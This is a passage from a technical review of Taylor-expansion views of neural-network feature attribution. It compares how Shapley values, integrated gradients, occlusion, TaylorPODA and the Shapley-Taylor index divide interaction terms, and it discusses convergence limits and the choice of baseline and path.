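For a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, HOPE computed the unmixed derivatives for each pixel up to sixth order in 0.05 seconds. Standard automatic differentiation took 1,129 seconds for the same derivatives and ran out of memory at seventh order. For a network with three inputs, HOPE computed all the mixed derivatives up to tenth order in 0.7 seconds.

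When several units feed into the next layer, the exact second derivative includes a term for each pair of units, but HOPE's printed rule keeps only the terms that pair a unit with itself. For example, if z1 and z2 both equal x and the output is z1·z2 = x², the true second derivative is 2, but the printed rule gives 0. The rule is exact for networks with one hidden layer and a linear output, because each unit contributes to the score separately. In deeper networks the missing terms are generally not zero, and omitting them accounts for some of HOPE's reduction in computation. Xiao and colleagues report close fits for deeper networks, so perhaps their code includes these terms or the terms happened to be small.

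Their most useful demonstration for attribution is a network trained on y = (x1² + x2)/2. They expanded it to second order at three points, multiplied out the polynomials and dropped small terms, which gave 0.55·x1² + 0.51·x2, 0.53·x1² + 0.45·x2 and 0.50·x1² + 0.48·x2. If expansions at distant points agree, that is good evidence that the polynomial describes the model over the whole area, and an analyst can check for this agreement without knowing the true function.

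HOPE cannot provide terms beyond first order in networks with ReLUs or max pooling. It also cannot reduce the number of mixed terms, and for images Xiao and colleagues compute only the derivatives that involve a single pixel. A heatmap made from these derivatives shows the effect of changing each pixel by itself and omits all interactions between pixels.

### When more terms make the estimate worse

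The logistic function has derivatives of every order, so one might expect that a long enough polynomial would always approximate it well. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression*, write out its expansion at zero:

1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) = 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480 − 17x⁷/80640 + …

| Highest degree | Estimate at x = 2 | Estimate at x = 6 |
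|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.833 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 13.7 |
| 7 | 0.873 | −45.3 |
| True value | 0.881 | 0.998 |

Each extra term improves the estimate at x = 2 but worsens it at x = 6, because the Taylor series around zero has a radius of convergence of π. This radius is the distance from zero to the nearest complex points where the function is infinite, which are x = πi and x = −πi, where e⁻ˣ = −1. The limit isn't visible in the function's graph over the real numbers, which is smooth everywhere.

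*Finite size effects in the correlation structure of stochastic neural networks* (2013) calculates the radius of convergence numerically and finds that it grows as the expansion point moves away from the centre of the curve. The exact value at a point a is √(a² + π²), the distance from a to πi. At a = 6 it is about 6.8, so an expansion at the input does converge at a baseline of zero, but slowly. With terms up to degree 1, 3, 5 and 7, the estimated contribution is 0.015, 0.146, 0.423 and 0.655, while the true difference is 0.498. Getting within 1% takes about 40 orders.

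A steeper curve has a smaller radius of convergence. For the lender's threshold model from the previous section, 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5))), the radius at an input of 0.52 is about 0.04, but the baseline is 0.52 away. Adding higher-order terms at that input therefore cannot correct the first-order contribution of 5.46 and would eventually increase the error.

In a network, the convergence limit applies to every unit. With one hidden layer of logistic units, the expansion converges if each unit's input changes by less than √(u² + π²) between the expansion point and the point where the expansion is evaluated, where u is the unit's input at the expansion point. Morala and colleagues convert such networks into polynomials by expanding every unit at zero. In one of their examples, the polynomial's predictions almost matched the network's. In another, many units received inputs outside the range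 where the expansion is accurate, and the polynomial failed. Across 500 simulations per setting, raising the polynomial's degree slightly lowered the average error but made the error much more variable.

Training can keep the units within range. *nn2poly* (2024), which describes software for extending this conversion to deeper networks, warns that the polynomial may "greatly diverge" from a network trained without limits on its weights. Its remedy is to shrink a hidden unit's weight vector whenever the vector's length exceeds 1. *NN2Poly*, the earlier paper on the method, notes that networks trained this way learn more slowly. A lender can use this approach when building a new model, but not to explain an existing one.

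Xiao and colleagues also tested how weight size affects the derivatives of networks with random weights. With small weights, the tenth derivative was about 10⁻¹⁹ times the first. With weights a thousand times larger, it was 7 billion times the first. The tenth-order Taylor term divides the derivative by 10!, but at a distance of 1 it would still be about 2,000 times the first-order term.

A Taylor series can converge even when the derivatives keep growing. The derivatives of sin(10x) grow tenfold with each order, yet its series at zero converges everywhere. At x = 1 the ninth-order term is about 2,756, although the function never exceeds 1, and later terms cancel it. Convergence alone is not enough for attribution, because a polynomial cut off at ninth order would be useless here.

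A polynomial can approximate the logistic function over a wide interval if it is fitted to that whole interval. Some systems that compute on encrypted data can only add and multiply, so they replace the logistic function with a polynomial. *Logistic regression model training based on the approximate homomorphic encryption* uses polynomials of degree 3, 5 and 7 fitted by least squares between −8 and 8, which give about 1.06, 0.98 and 0.99 at x = 6. *Web-Based Privacy-Preserving Multicenter Medical Data Analysis Tools Via Threshold Homomorphic Encryption* chooses the same kind of fit over a Taylor polynomial because the Taylor error grows with the input. However, the coefficients of a fitted polynomial describe the whole interval and are no longer derivatives at any one point.

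### Arguments that assume an infinite expansion

Some theoretical arguments write a network as an infinite Taylor series and treat attribution methods as ways of dividing up its terms. Xiao and colleagues state that a network built from infinitely differentiable parts is equivalent to its infinite Taylor polynomial, but the logistic function is a counterexample. Such arguments are valid only if the series converges to the model's score at the point of interest, and it often doesn't for common models expanded around a typical baseline.

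ReLU networks fail it in a different way. The series is the linear function that the network computes in the region around the expansion point. It converges everywhere, but outside that region it can converge to the wrong value, as it does at the baseline of the small ReLU network from the section on first-order contributions.

Even when the total converges, the contributions may not. An example is a logistic model of the difference between two features, f(x1, x2) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x1 − x2))), with an input of (6, 6) and a baseline of (0, 0). The model outputs 0.5 at both points, and the terms of each degree add up to exactly zero, so the total gap is zero at every order. But the independent terms for x1 add up to 1.5 through first order, −3.0 through third and 13.2 through fifth, and those for x2 are equal and opposite. These contributions grow without limit as the order increases, and an analyst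 who checked only the total for completeness would miss it.

There are two ways to repair such an argument. One is to stop at a fixed order and keep the remainder, which is valid for any model with enough derivatives along the path but leaves an unexplained amount to bound or allocate. The other is to replace the infinite sums with differences in score. When the series at the baseline converges, a feature's independent terms add up to the change in score from moving that feature alone, and this change exists even when the series diverges. In the example, moving x1 alone from 0 to 6 raises the score by 0.498, moving x2 alone lowers it by 0.498, and the interaction is zero. This takes four queries and no derivatives. With 20 features, doing the same for every group of features would take 2²⁰ queries, about a million.

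## Dividing interaction terms among features

In the expansion at the baseline, x1 accounts for 10 of the running example's 14 points by itself, and the other 4 belong to x1 and x2 together. Giving each feature a single number requires dividing those 4 points, and the polynomial doesn't determine how. The contributions of x1 and x2 could be 10 and 4, 12 and 2, or 14 and 0, since each pair adds up to the score of 14.

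### Sharing rules

Deng and colleagues treat attribution methods as ways of dividing Taylor terms among features. They define a correct division as one in which each feature receives all of its own independent terms and each interaction term is divided entirely among the features that appear in it. Their earlier paper, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, applied this idea to seven methods, and they later extended it to fourteen.

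Their later paper, *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, gives the example of a classifier whose score for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. Each feature is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it is not. With all three objects present, the score is 5. The book accounts for 3 points by itself, and the other 2 require all three objects. Splitting those 2 points equally among the three objects would give the book about 3.67 in total and the desk and lamp about 0.67 each.

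The table shows the share of each Taylor term that several methods assign to feature i, with the expansion taken at the baseline. The number of features in the term is s, the exponent of feature i is κᵢ, and the sum of the exponents is k. For example, in x1²·x2, s is 2, κ₁ is 2, and k is 3.

| Method | Independent terms of feature i | Interaction terms that involve feature i |
|---|---|---|
| Adding feature i alone to the baseline | All | None |
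| Shapley value | All | 1/s of each |
| Integrated gradients | All | κᵢ/k of each |
| Occlusion (resetting feature i alone) | All | All of each |
| Gradient × input, zero baseline | κᵢ times each | κᵢ times each |

DeepLIFT's standard rule divides interaction terms in the same way as integrated gradients, but one layer at a time. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, divides them into equal shares in each layer.

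The later paper judges methods by three principles: a method should leave only a small remainder, give a feature no share of terms that do not involve it, and distribute each term exactly once. Shapley values, integrated gradients and four related methods meet all three. Some versions of LRP break the second principle because they separate a unit's positive inputs from its negative ones, then give positive inputs part of the interactions among negative inputs. Occluding a whole patch of an image also breaks it, because every pixel in the patch receives the patch's total, even a pixel that the network ignores.

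In the paper's experiments, methods that met all three principles usually had lower infidelity on networks for handwritten digits, and they were slightly better at locating objects in photographs. The paper also compared its formulas with the attributions that the methods produce. For a network with sigmoid units, terms up to second order reproduced occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients with average errors of about 1% to 2.5%. But each baseline in that test was the input plus random noise. A second-order polynomial should be accurate over such short distances, so the result is weak evidence for its accuracy with more distant baselines, such as a black image or a typical applicant.

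### Shapley values and Harsanyi dividends

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the players. In attribution, the players are the features, and an absent feature takes its baseline value. In the running example, adding x1 first raises the score by 10, and adding x2 afterwards raises it by another 4. In the other order, x2 adds nothing and x1 then adds 14. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving 12 to x1 and 2 to x2, so each feature receives half of the interaction.

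Equal shares result for any number of features, and a quantity called the Harsanyi dividend shows why. The dividend of a group S is the part of the score that appears only when every feature in S is present:

H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(x_T),

where the sum runs over all groups T within S, including the empty group and S itself. |S| and |T| are the numbers of features in the groups, and x_T takes the input's values for the features in T and baseline values for the rest. For the pair in the running example, the dividend is f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 14 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 4.

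*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* proves that H(S) equals the sum of the Taylor terms that involve exactly the features in S, provided that the series at the baseline represents the model. A feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus H(S)/|S| for every larger group S that contains it.

Computing the dividend requires only the model's scores, so the method also works for models without a useful Taylor series. For the lender that measures risk by the larger of two debts, 1.01 and 1, the dividend of the pair is −1. Each debt gets half of that, so the Shapley values are 0.51 and 0.50, whereas gradient × input gave 1.01 and 0.

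The case for equal shares rests on four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together: completeness, linearity, symmetry, and a rule giving any feature that never interacts with others exactly its own effect. Symmetry requires equal contributions from two features if adding either one to any group has the same effect. A dividend appears only when the whole group is present, so the group's features are interchangeable and, by symmetry, share it equally. But they are interchangeable only if each feature has just two states, present and absent. A model with inputs such as income or debt also has scores for the values in between, which the Shapley value never uses.

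### Equal shares or shares by exponent

Shapley values and integrated gradients both give 12 and 2 in the running example, because both features have an exponent of 1 in the interaction term. They differ for f(x1, x2) = x1²·x2. With the same input and baseline, the score is 4:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Integrated gradients gives x1 twice as much attribution as x2 because the score is twice as sensitive to proportional changes in x1. At any point on the line between the baseline and the input, except the baseline itself, raising x1 by 1% raises the score by about 2%, while raising x2 by 1% raises it by 1%.

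*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) uses a more extreme example, x1¹⁰⁰·x2, with both features equal to 2 and a baseline of zero. Shapley values divide the score equally, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x1, a division the paper calls "much more equitable". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that integrated gradients is the only method that divides products of powers in this way and satisfies a continuity condition on Taylor approximations.

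However, exponents depend on how the features are encoded. Suppose a model computes the value of a square plot of land as x1²·x2, where x1 is the length of a side and x2 is the price per square metre. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives two-thirds of the value to the side length. If the model takes the plot's area as input instead, the value is area times price, and each gets half. Shapley values give each feature half under both encodings. If a feature can only be 0 or 1, its exponent doesn't even affect the prediction, because x1² equals x1. Equal shares therefore seem the safer default for tabular data, where people often choose encodings for convenience.

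*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* also prefers equal shares for images, but for a less convincing reason. It argues that integrated gradients gives larger shares of an interaction to pixels with larger values, such as white ones. But the shares in the paper's own formula depend on exponents, not pixel values. In the term x1·x2, each pixel gets half even if one has the value 255 and the other 1. With a black baseline, integrated gradients and equal sharing both give zero to every black pixel, so changing the sharing rule does not remove the bias towards white pixels.

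### Occlusion, described from both ends

Occlusion resets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how far the score falls. In the running example this gives 14 and 4, which add up to 4 points too many. The Taylor account of this error depends on the expansion point:

| Expansion point | Terms for x1, x2 and the pair | How occlusion gets 14 for x1 | How occlusion gets 4 for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
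| Input (2, 1) | 14, 4, −4 | Independent terms only | Independent terms only |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 10, 0, 4 | 10 plus the whole interaction | 0 plus the whole interaction |

In 2021, Deng and colleagues expanded the model at the input and listed occlusion among the methods that ignore interactions. Their later paper expands at the baseline, where occlusion counts each interaction once for every feature involved. Both descriptions are correct, because the same occlusion scores can leave out an interaction of −4 in the expansion at the input and count an interaction of 4 twice in the expansion at the baseline. Whether a method "ignores interactions" therefore depends on where the expansion starts, and it would be a mistake to choose between methods on that basis without checking the starting point.

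Conversely, adding each feature alone to the baseline gives 10 and 0, which are the independent terms of the expansion at the baseline. In terms of the expansion at the input, these values are 14 − 4 and 4 − 4, so each feature's value includes the whole interaction.

Shapley values and integrated gradients use the same sharing rule whether the expansion starts from the baseline or the input. Starting from the input, each feature gets half of the −4, which gives 14 − 2 = 12 and 4 − 2 = 2, as before. The two expansions give the same attributions for any number of features, as long as both series converge. This agreement is arguably a better reason to prefer these two methods than the three principles are, because it does not depend on the choice of expansion point.

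The later paper describes gradient × input as keeping only the first-order term of the expansion. That is true of an expansion at the input, but the paper defines its terms with derivatives at the baseline, where the first-order term for x1 is 6 instead of 18. Gradient × input multiplies each term of the baseline expansion by the feature's exponent in that term and adds the results, which for x1 gives 1·6 + 2·4 + 1·4 = 18. Integrated gradients also divides each term by its degree before adding, which gives 6 + 8/2 + 4/2 = 12.

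### TaylorPODA's adjustable shares

Tang and colleagues object to any fixed rule, on the grounds that nobody knows in advance how an opaque model combines its features. Their method, TaylorPODA, adjusts the shares for each prediction. It keeps to three postulates:

- Precision: a feature receives all of its own independent terms, and no other feature receives any of them.
- Federation: an interaction term goes only to the features involved.
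- Zero-discrepancy: the attribution is complete.

The method starts from occlusion and subtracts the excess. The contribution of feature i is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i) − Σ (1 − ξᵢ,S) · H(S),

where the sum runs over every group S of two or more features that includes i. The number ξᵢ,S is the share of the group's dividend that feature i keeps. It lies between 0 and 1, and the shares within each group add up to 1.

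Tang and colleagues obtain the score "without i" by averaging the model's output over possible values of the missing feature. The result that dividends equal Taylor terms assumes a single baseline, so the running example keeps (0, 0) as its baseline. If x1 keeps a share ξ of the interaction, the formula gives 10 + 4ξ to x1 and 4 − 4ξ to x2. Every split from (10, 4) to (14, 0) meets the three postulates. The split (18, −4) also meets them, but TaylorPODA's limits on the shares exclude it. The postulates therefore rule out some bad attributions but do not determine a single attribution.

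TaylorPODA chooses among the remaining answers with a measure called AUP, the area under the prediction recovery error curve:

1. Draw 16 random sets of shares, with every possible division of a dividend equally likely.
2. Compute the contributions for each set.
3. Rank the features by the absolute size of their contributions.
4. Reveal the features to the model one at a time in that order, and add up the prediction's distance from f(x) after each step. This total is the AUP.
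5. Keep the set of shares with the lowest AUP.

AUP depends only on the ranking. In the running example, x1 ranks first under every allowed split. Revealing it gives a score of 10, which is 4 away from the final score, and revealing x2 removes the difference. The AUP is 4 for all 16 candidates, so it provides no basis for choosing between them, and the reported contributions depend on the random draw. Another run could give an applicant different numbers for the same decision. With more features, the AUP can distinguish between candidates that rank them differently, but it still cannot determine whether a contribution should be 11 or 13.

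The main experiments used neural networks with smooth activation functions on six tabular datasets, with 100 test cases from each. WeightedSHAP, a variant of SHAP by Kwon and Zou, also chooses among 16 candidates by AUP. It varies the weights on groups of different sizes and gives up completeness. Lower values are better:

| Dataset | Occlusion | LIME | SHAP | WeightedSHAP | TaylorPODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
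| Cancer (benign or malignant) | 0.672 | 0.790 | 0.874 | 0.519 | 0.601 |
| Rice (variety) | 0.595 | 0.694 | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.493 |
| Titanic (survival) | 0.530 | 0.625 | 0.516 | 0.392 | 0.444 |
| Abalone (age) | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.092 |
| California (house prices) | 0.171 | 0.263 | 0.186 | 0.133 | 0.154 |
| Concrete (strength) | 0.373 | 0.343 | 0.274 | 0.226 | 0.221 |

WeightedSHAP did better on four datasets and TaylorPODA on two, although their confidence intervals overlap on all six. Both methods pick the candidate with the lowest AUP, so they unsurprisingly beat methods that don't use AUP. Tang and colleagues report two other measures, but these also test how the features are ranked. TaylorPODA seems to keep SHAP's completeness while ranking features better by the measure it optimises. The results don't show that its shares describe the model more accurately than equal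 shares.

The advantage was smaller for models made of decision trees, where WeightedSHAP had the lower AUP on five datasets and tied on Abalone. Plain occlusion, which involves no optimisation, beat TaylorPODA on California and Titanic.

### The cost of TaylorPODA and its shortcut

Calculating every dividend requires the model's score for every possible group of present features. That is 256 scores for eight features and about a million for 20, and each score may be an average over many model queries. Exact Shapley values also require all these scores, but sampling random feature orders gives a good estimate. TaylorPODA has no comparable method yet.

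For images of handwritten digits, Tang and colleagues calculate dividends only for groups up to a chosen size. They cite evidence that most dividends in well-trained networks are small, and they show the same pattern in an example from the California data. But an image has a huge number of large groups, so even small dividends can have a large total.

The shortcut also violates the zero-discrepancy postulate. TaylorPODA starts from occlusion, which gives every feature the whole of each interaction, and the truncated formula removes the excess only for small groups. In the study-room example with a limit of two, the pairs have dividends of zero, so the formula subtracts nothing and gives the same attributions as occlusion: 5 for the book, 2 for the desk and 2 for the lamp. These add up to 9, but the score is 5.

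Tang and colleagues give a bound on the truncation error, but its derivation fails when large groups have dividends of opposite signs. Suppose a feature belongs to two omitted groups with dividends of 1 and −1, and its shares of them are 0.2 and 0.8. The derivation limits the error to the sum of the dividends, which is zero, but the actual error is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

### Reporting interactions separately

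The sharing problem arises because a list with one number per feature has no place for an interaction. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, therefore give groups of features their own entries, up to a size k that the user chooses. For k = 2, the calculation works as follows:

1. Each feature's own entry is the change in score from adding it alone to the baseline.
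2. Put all the features in a random order.
3. For each pair i and j, start from the set T of features that come before both, and calculate f(T with i and j) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T).
4. Average the result for each pair over all orders.

In the running example, this gives 10 to x1, 0 to x2 and 4 to the pair. With k = 1 there are no entries for pairs, and the index is the ordinary Shapley value.

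For a general k and n features, the entry for a group S of size k is

(k/n) · Σ δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

where the sum runs over all sets T of features outside S. The quantity δ_S(T) is the interaction within S when the features in T are already present, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1. The entry for a smaller group is simply its Harsanyi dividend.

The entries of the Shapley-Taylor index always add up to f(x) − f(b). *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the entries of an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, may not do so once it includes pairs. In the study-room example, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each of the three pairs 2/3 of a point, which adds up to the interaction's 2 points. The older index gives each pair 1 point, for a total of 3.

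Dhamdhere and colleagues also compare the two indices on majority voting. Suppose a lender approves an applicant who passes at least two of three checks, and this applicant passes all three. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair of checks 1/3 and each single check zero. The older index gives every pair zero, even though approval requires at least two passes.

Reporting pairs doesn't solve the sharing problem, because interactions among three or more features must still be divided among pairs. In the study-room example, the 2 points come from all three objects together, but with k = 2 the index divides them among three pairs, none of which has any effect by itself. Setting k = 3 would report them correctly but make the list longer. With 20 features, k = 2 already produces 210 entries.

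Unlike the Shapley value, the index also depends on whether it starts from the baseline and adds features or starts from the input and removes them. In the running example, starting from the input would give 14, 4 and −4 instead of 10, 0 and 4. The axioms take the starting point as given, so they don't determine which one to use.

The name refers to a connection with Taylor's theorem. If each feature i is present with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the expected score in the running example is 10·p₁ + 4·p₁·p₂. Its first derivatives at (0, 0) are the entries for single features, and its mixed second derivative is the entry for the pair. No probability in an expected score of this kind has an exponent above 1, so the expansion always has finitely many terms and the convergence problems of the previous section cannot occur, even for a decision tree.

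Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In a hundred test sentences, the strong interactions included negation, such as the effect of "won't" on "disappointed". In a random forest that predicts house prices, the two features' effects overlapped in most of the influential pairs. When the predicted price was below average, each feature's own effect was negative and the interaction was positive, because either feature alone already accounted for much of the pair's combined reduction in the prediction. Calculating the index exactly takes exponentially many queries, so for text they studied only a few influential words, which they selected with integrated gradients.

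### The same terms without derivatives

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the Taylor terms through functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), a statistical method that writes a model as a constant, plus one function for each feature, one for each pair, and so on. To find the effect of a group of features, one holds them at their input values, averages the model's score over the other features, and subtracts the effects of all smaller groups within it, including the constant.

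If the other features take their baseline values, the effects are the Harsanyi dividends. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that these equal the grouped Taylor terms whenever the Taylor series at the baseline represents the model. An analyst who only wants Shapley values or occlusion therefore doesn't need derivatives. Dividing terms among features by exponent still requires them, because each dividend sums all the terms for a group of features and the exponents can't be read from the total.

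Functional ANOVA can also replace the single baseline with a population, in two ways. The marginal version draws the missing features from the data regardless of the known features, while the conditional version draws them from cases that match the known features. The two versions can give different results when features are correlated.

Suppose a model's score is simply the applicant's standardised income, and the tax they paid is a second feature that the model ignores. The two are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 1 for this applicant:

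| Version | Income alone | Tax alone | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) or marginal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

Under the conditional version, tax gets almost half the credit because it reveals a good deal about income. The interaction of −0.9 comes from the data, since the model uses only one feature. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, Fumagalli and colleagues similarly found that a feature with no effect on the outcome had as large a conditional effect as the features that mattered. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes the same distinction for the Shapley-Taylor index, which ignores unused features in its marginal version but not in its conditional one. The baseline or marginal version is better for finding out what a model does with its inputs, while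 the conditional version measures what each feature reveals.

Fumagalli and colleagues also classify attributions by how much of the interactions they include. A pure effect includes none, a partial effect includes a share, and a full effect includes all of them. For single features, these are the effect of adding the feature alone, its Shapley value, and occlusion:

| Feature | Pure | Partial | Full |
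|---|---|---|---|
| x1 in the running example | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| x2 in the running example | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Debt of 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Debt of 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

In one of their examples, a sentiment model scores the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" is negative because the word lowers the score by itself, while its partial and full effects are positive because it has strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". Any sharing rule that gives "but" a single number would hide this difference.

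Calculating both the pure and full effects of 20 features takes only 42 queries with a single baseline, compared with about a million for exact Shapley values. The gap between a feature's two effects is the sum of all the interactions that involve it. If the gap is small for every feature, the choice of sharing rule probably matters little, though interactions with opposite signs can cancel. For the two debts, the gap is one point, and a lender would do better to tell the applicant that either debt alone produces almost the same risk as both together than to report shares of 0.51 and 0.50.

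## Averaging gradients along a path or expanding layer by layer

A strongly non-linear model may have no single Taylor expansion that is useful to divide among the input features, so several methods combine many local linear approximations. SmoothGrad averages gradients around the input, integrated gradients adds up the contributions from short steps between a baseline and the input, and deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately.

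### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results. For normally distributed noise ε with standard deviation σ, it estimates

E[∇f(x + ε)].

Averaging and differentiating can be done in either order, so this is also the gradient of E[f(x + ε)], the model's average score around x. SmoothGrad therefore gives the gradient of a smoothed model, and a larger σ smooths over a wider area.

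Samek and colleagues ran an image classifier on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score did. Averaging removes much of this fluctuation. The random error falls with the square root of the number of copies averaged, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many gradients.

The lender's threshold model, 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5))), shows the effect of the noise level. Each value in the table is a smoothed slope times the distance from a baseline of 0.

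| Noise σ | Contribution at 0.52 | Contribution at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Actual difference | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Adding even a little noise is a big improvement, because these two similar applicants then get similar contributions. But the size of the contributions depends mostly on σ, and an analyst would need to already know the correct contributions to choose the right σ.

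SmoothGrad also helps with the two debts of 1.01 and 1, where the model's score is the larger debt. Gradient × input attributes 1.01 to the first debt and 0 to the second. With σ = 0.1, the first debt is larger in about 53% of the noisy copies, so the smoothed contributions are about 0.53 and 0.47. For debts of 2 and 1, the same noise almost never changes which is larger, so the contributions stay at 2 and 0.

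SmoothGrad doesn't help with the running example, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x1² + 2·x1·x2. Smoothing this function only adds the constant σ², so the slopes at (2, 1) are still 9 and 4, and the contributions still add up to 22 instead of 14. The error comes from the distance to the baseline, but SmoothGrad samples gradients only around the input.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients measures the slopes all along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x. Feature i's contribution is its average slope on that line times its total change:

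cᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(b + t·(x − b)) dt.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) = f(b + t·(x − b)) be the score after a fraction t of the journey. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(b + t·(x − b)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on the left and the sum of the contributions on the right, so the contributions add up to f(x) − f(b). Samek and colleagues write that they add up to f(x), which is true only when the baseline's score, f(b), is zero.

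The contributions from integrated gradients still add up to the change in output if the function's slope changes abruptly, but not necessarily if its output jumps. In the small ReLU network from the section on first-order contributions, the slope with respect to each input is 0 for the first third of the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and 2 after that. Integrated gradients gives 2 · 2 · ⅔ ≈ 2.67 to x1 and 1 · 2 · ⅔ ≈ 1.33 to x2. These add up to 4, the actual difference, whereas gradient × input gives 6. A decision tree's score changes only in jumps, so every contribution is zero even if the score rises from 0 to 1.

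In the running example, the midpoint between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1) is (1, 0.5). The slopes there are 6 and 2, and multiplying them by the changes of 2 and 1 gives 12 and 2. This single step is exact because the gradient of a quadratic function changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so its average is its value at the midpoint. Averaging the slopes at the two ends is also exact, and amounts to averaging the 18 and 4 from the input with the 6 and 0 from the baseline.

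### Choosing the number of steps

For other functions, software divides the line into N equal steps and measures the slopes at the middle of each. The error in feature i's contribution is at most

|xᵢ − bᵢ| · K / (24·N²),

where K bounds the second derivative of that feature's slope with respect to t. Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, but K can be enormous for a model with a sharp threshold. The table compares an ordinary logistic function with the lender's threshold model.

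| Steps | Logistic function, from 0 to 6 | Threshold model, from 0 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.498 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 1.225 |
| 20 | 0.498 | 1.018 |
| 50 | 0.498 | 1.000 |
| Actual difference | 0.498 | 1.000 |

With five steps, the threshold model's steep section falls mostly between two of the points where the gradient is measured. Comparing the sum of the contributions with f(x) − f(b) reveals the resulting error. Errors in different features can still cancel in the sum, so it's safer to keep doubling the number of steps, N, until the individual contributions also stop changing.

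The result also depends on where the slope is measured within each step. The algorithm that Samek and colleagues print uses the start. In the running example, five steps measured this way add up to 12.4, while measuring at the end of each step gives 15.6 and measuring at the midpoint gives exactly 14. Midpoints require no extra gradients, so there is little reason to use anything else for a smooth model.

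### Choosing the path and the baseline

Completeness holds for any continuous path made of smooth pieces, so it can't determine which path to use. The choice of path affects how an interaction is divided between the features. In the running example, raising x1 from 0 to 2 and then x2 from 0 to 1 gives contributions of 10 for x1 and 4 for x2. Raising x2 first gives 14 and 0, and the straight line gives 12 and 2.

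A straight path is simple, but it can pass through inputs that could not occur. The path from a black image to a photograph passes through darkened photographs, which look reasonably natural, but the path between two loan applicants may include an impossible applicant with 1.4 dependants. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives that adapt the path to the model, gradually sharpen a blurred image, or use a generative model to keep the inputs realistic. A realistic path probably makes the gradients more meaningful, but the result then depends on a second model or on further design choices.

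The baseline affects the attributions at least as much as the path does. The table shows integrated gradients for the running example from three baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline score | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 16 | −2 | 14 |
| Average of the three | 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Every row is complete for its own baseline. In the second row, x2 gets zero because its value is the same in the input and the baseline.

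The last row of the table is a small example of expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Deng and colleagues explain that averaging makes a single baseline less likely to dominate the result. If the baselines are a sample of past applicants, the contributions add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the sample's average score, which lenders often want to explain. But the average can conceal differences between baselines. For example, x2's contributions of 2 and −2 average to zero, so an analyst should also report the spread.

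Samek and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network without biases, the average gradient along the line from zero to the input equals the gradient at the input. Integrated gradients therefore assigns 1.01 and 0 to the two debts, as gradient × input does.

In their experiments, Samek and colleagues therefore started from five random points near zero and took five steps from each. The debts example shows why several starting points help. From a baseline of (0.1, 0), the first debt is larger along the whole path, and the contributions are 0.91 and 0. From (0, 0.1), the second debt is larger for 91% of the path, and the contributions are 0.09 and 0.82. The averages are 0.50 and 0.41, which is much closer to an equal split. The drawback is that this takes 25 gradients instead of 1. If an analyst can only query the model, each gradient has to be estimated separately, though methods such as GEEX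 share queries along the path.

### Integrated Hessians and composed attributions

Integrated gradients gives each feature one number, which includes its share of any interactions. Integrated Hessians separates the interactions by applying integrated gradients twice. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) extends this to applying integrated gradients any number of times.

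They treat attribution as an operator, a procedure that turns one function into another. Write Aᵢf for the contribution of feature i as a function of the input, with the baseline fixed. For the running example with a baseline of zero,

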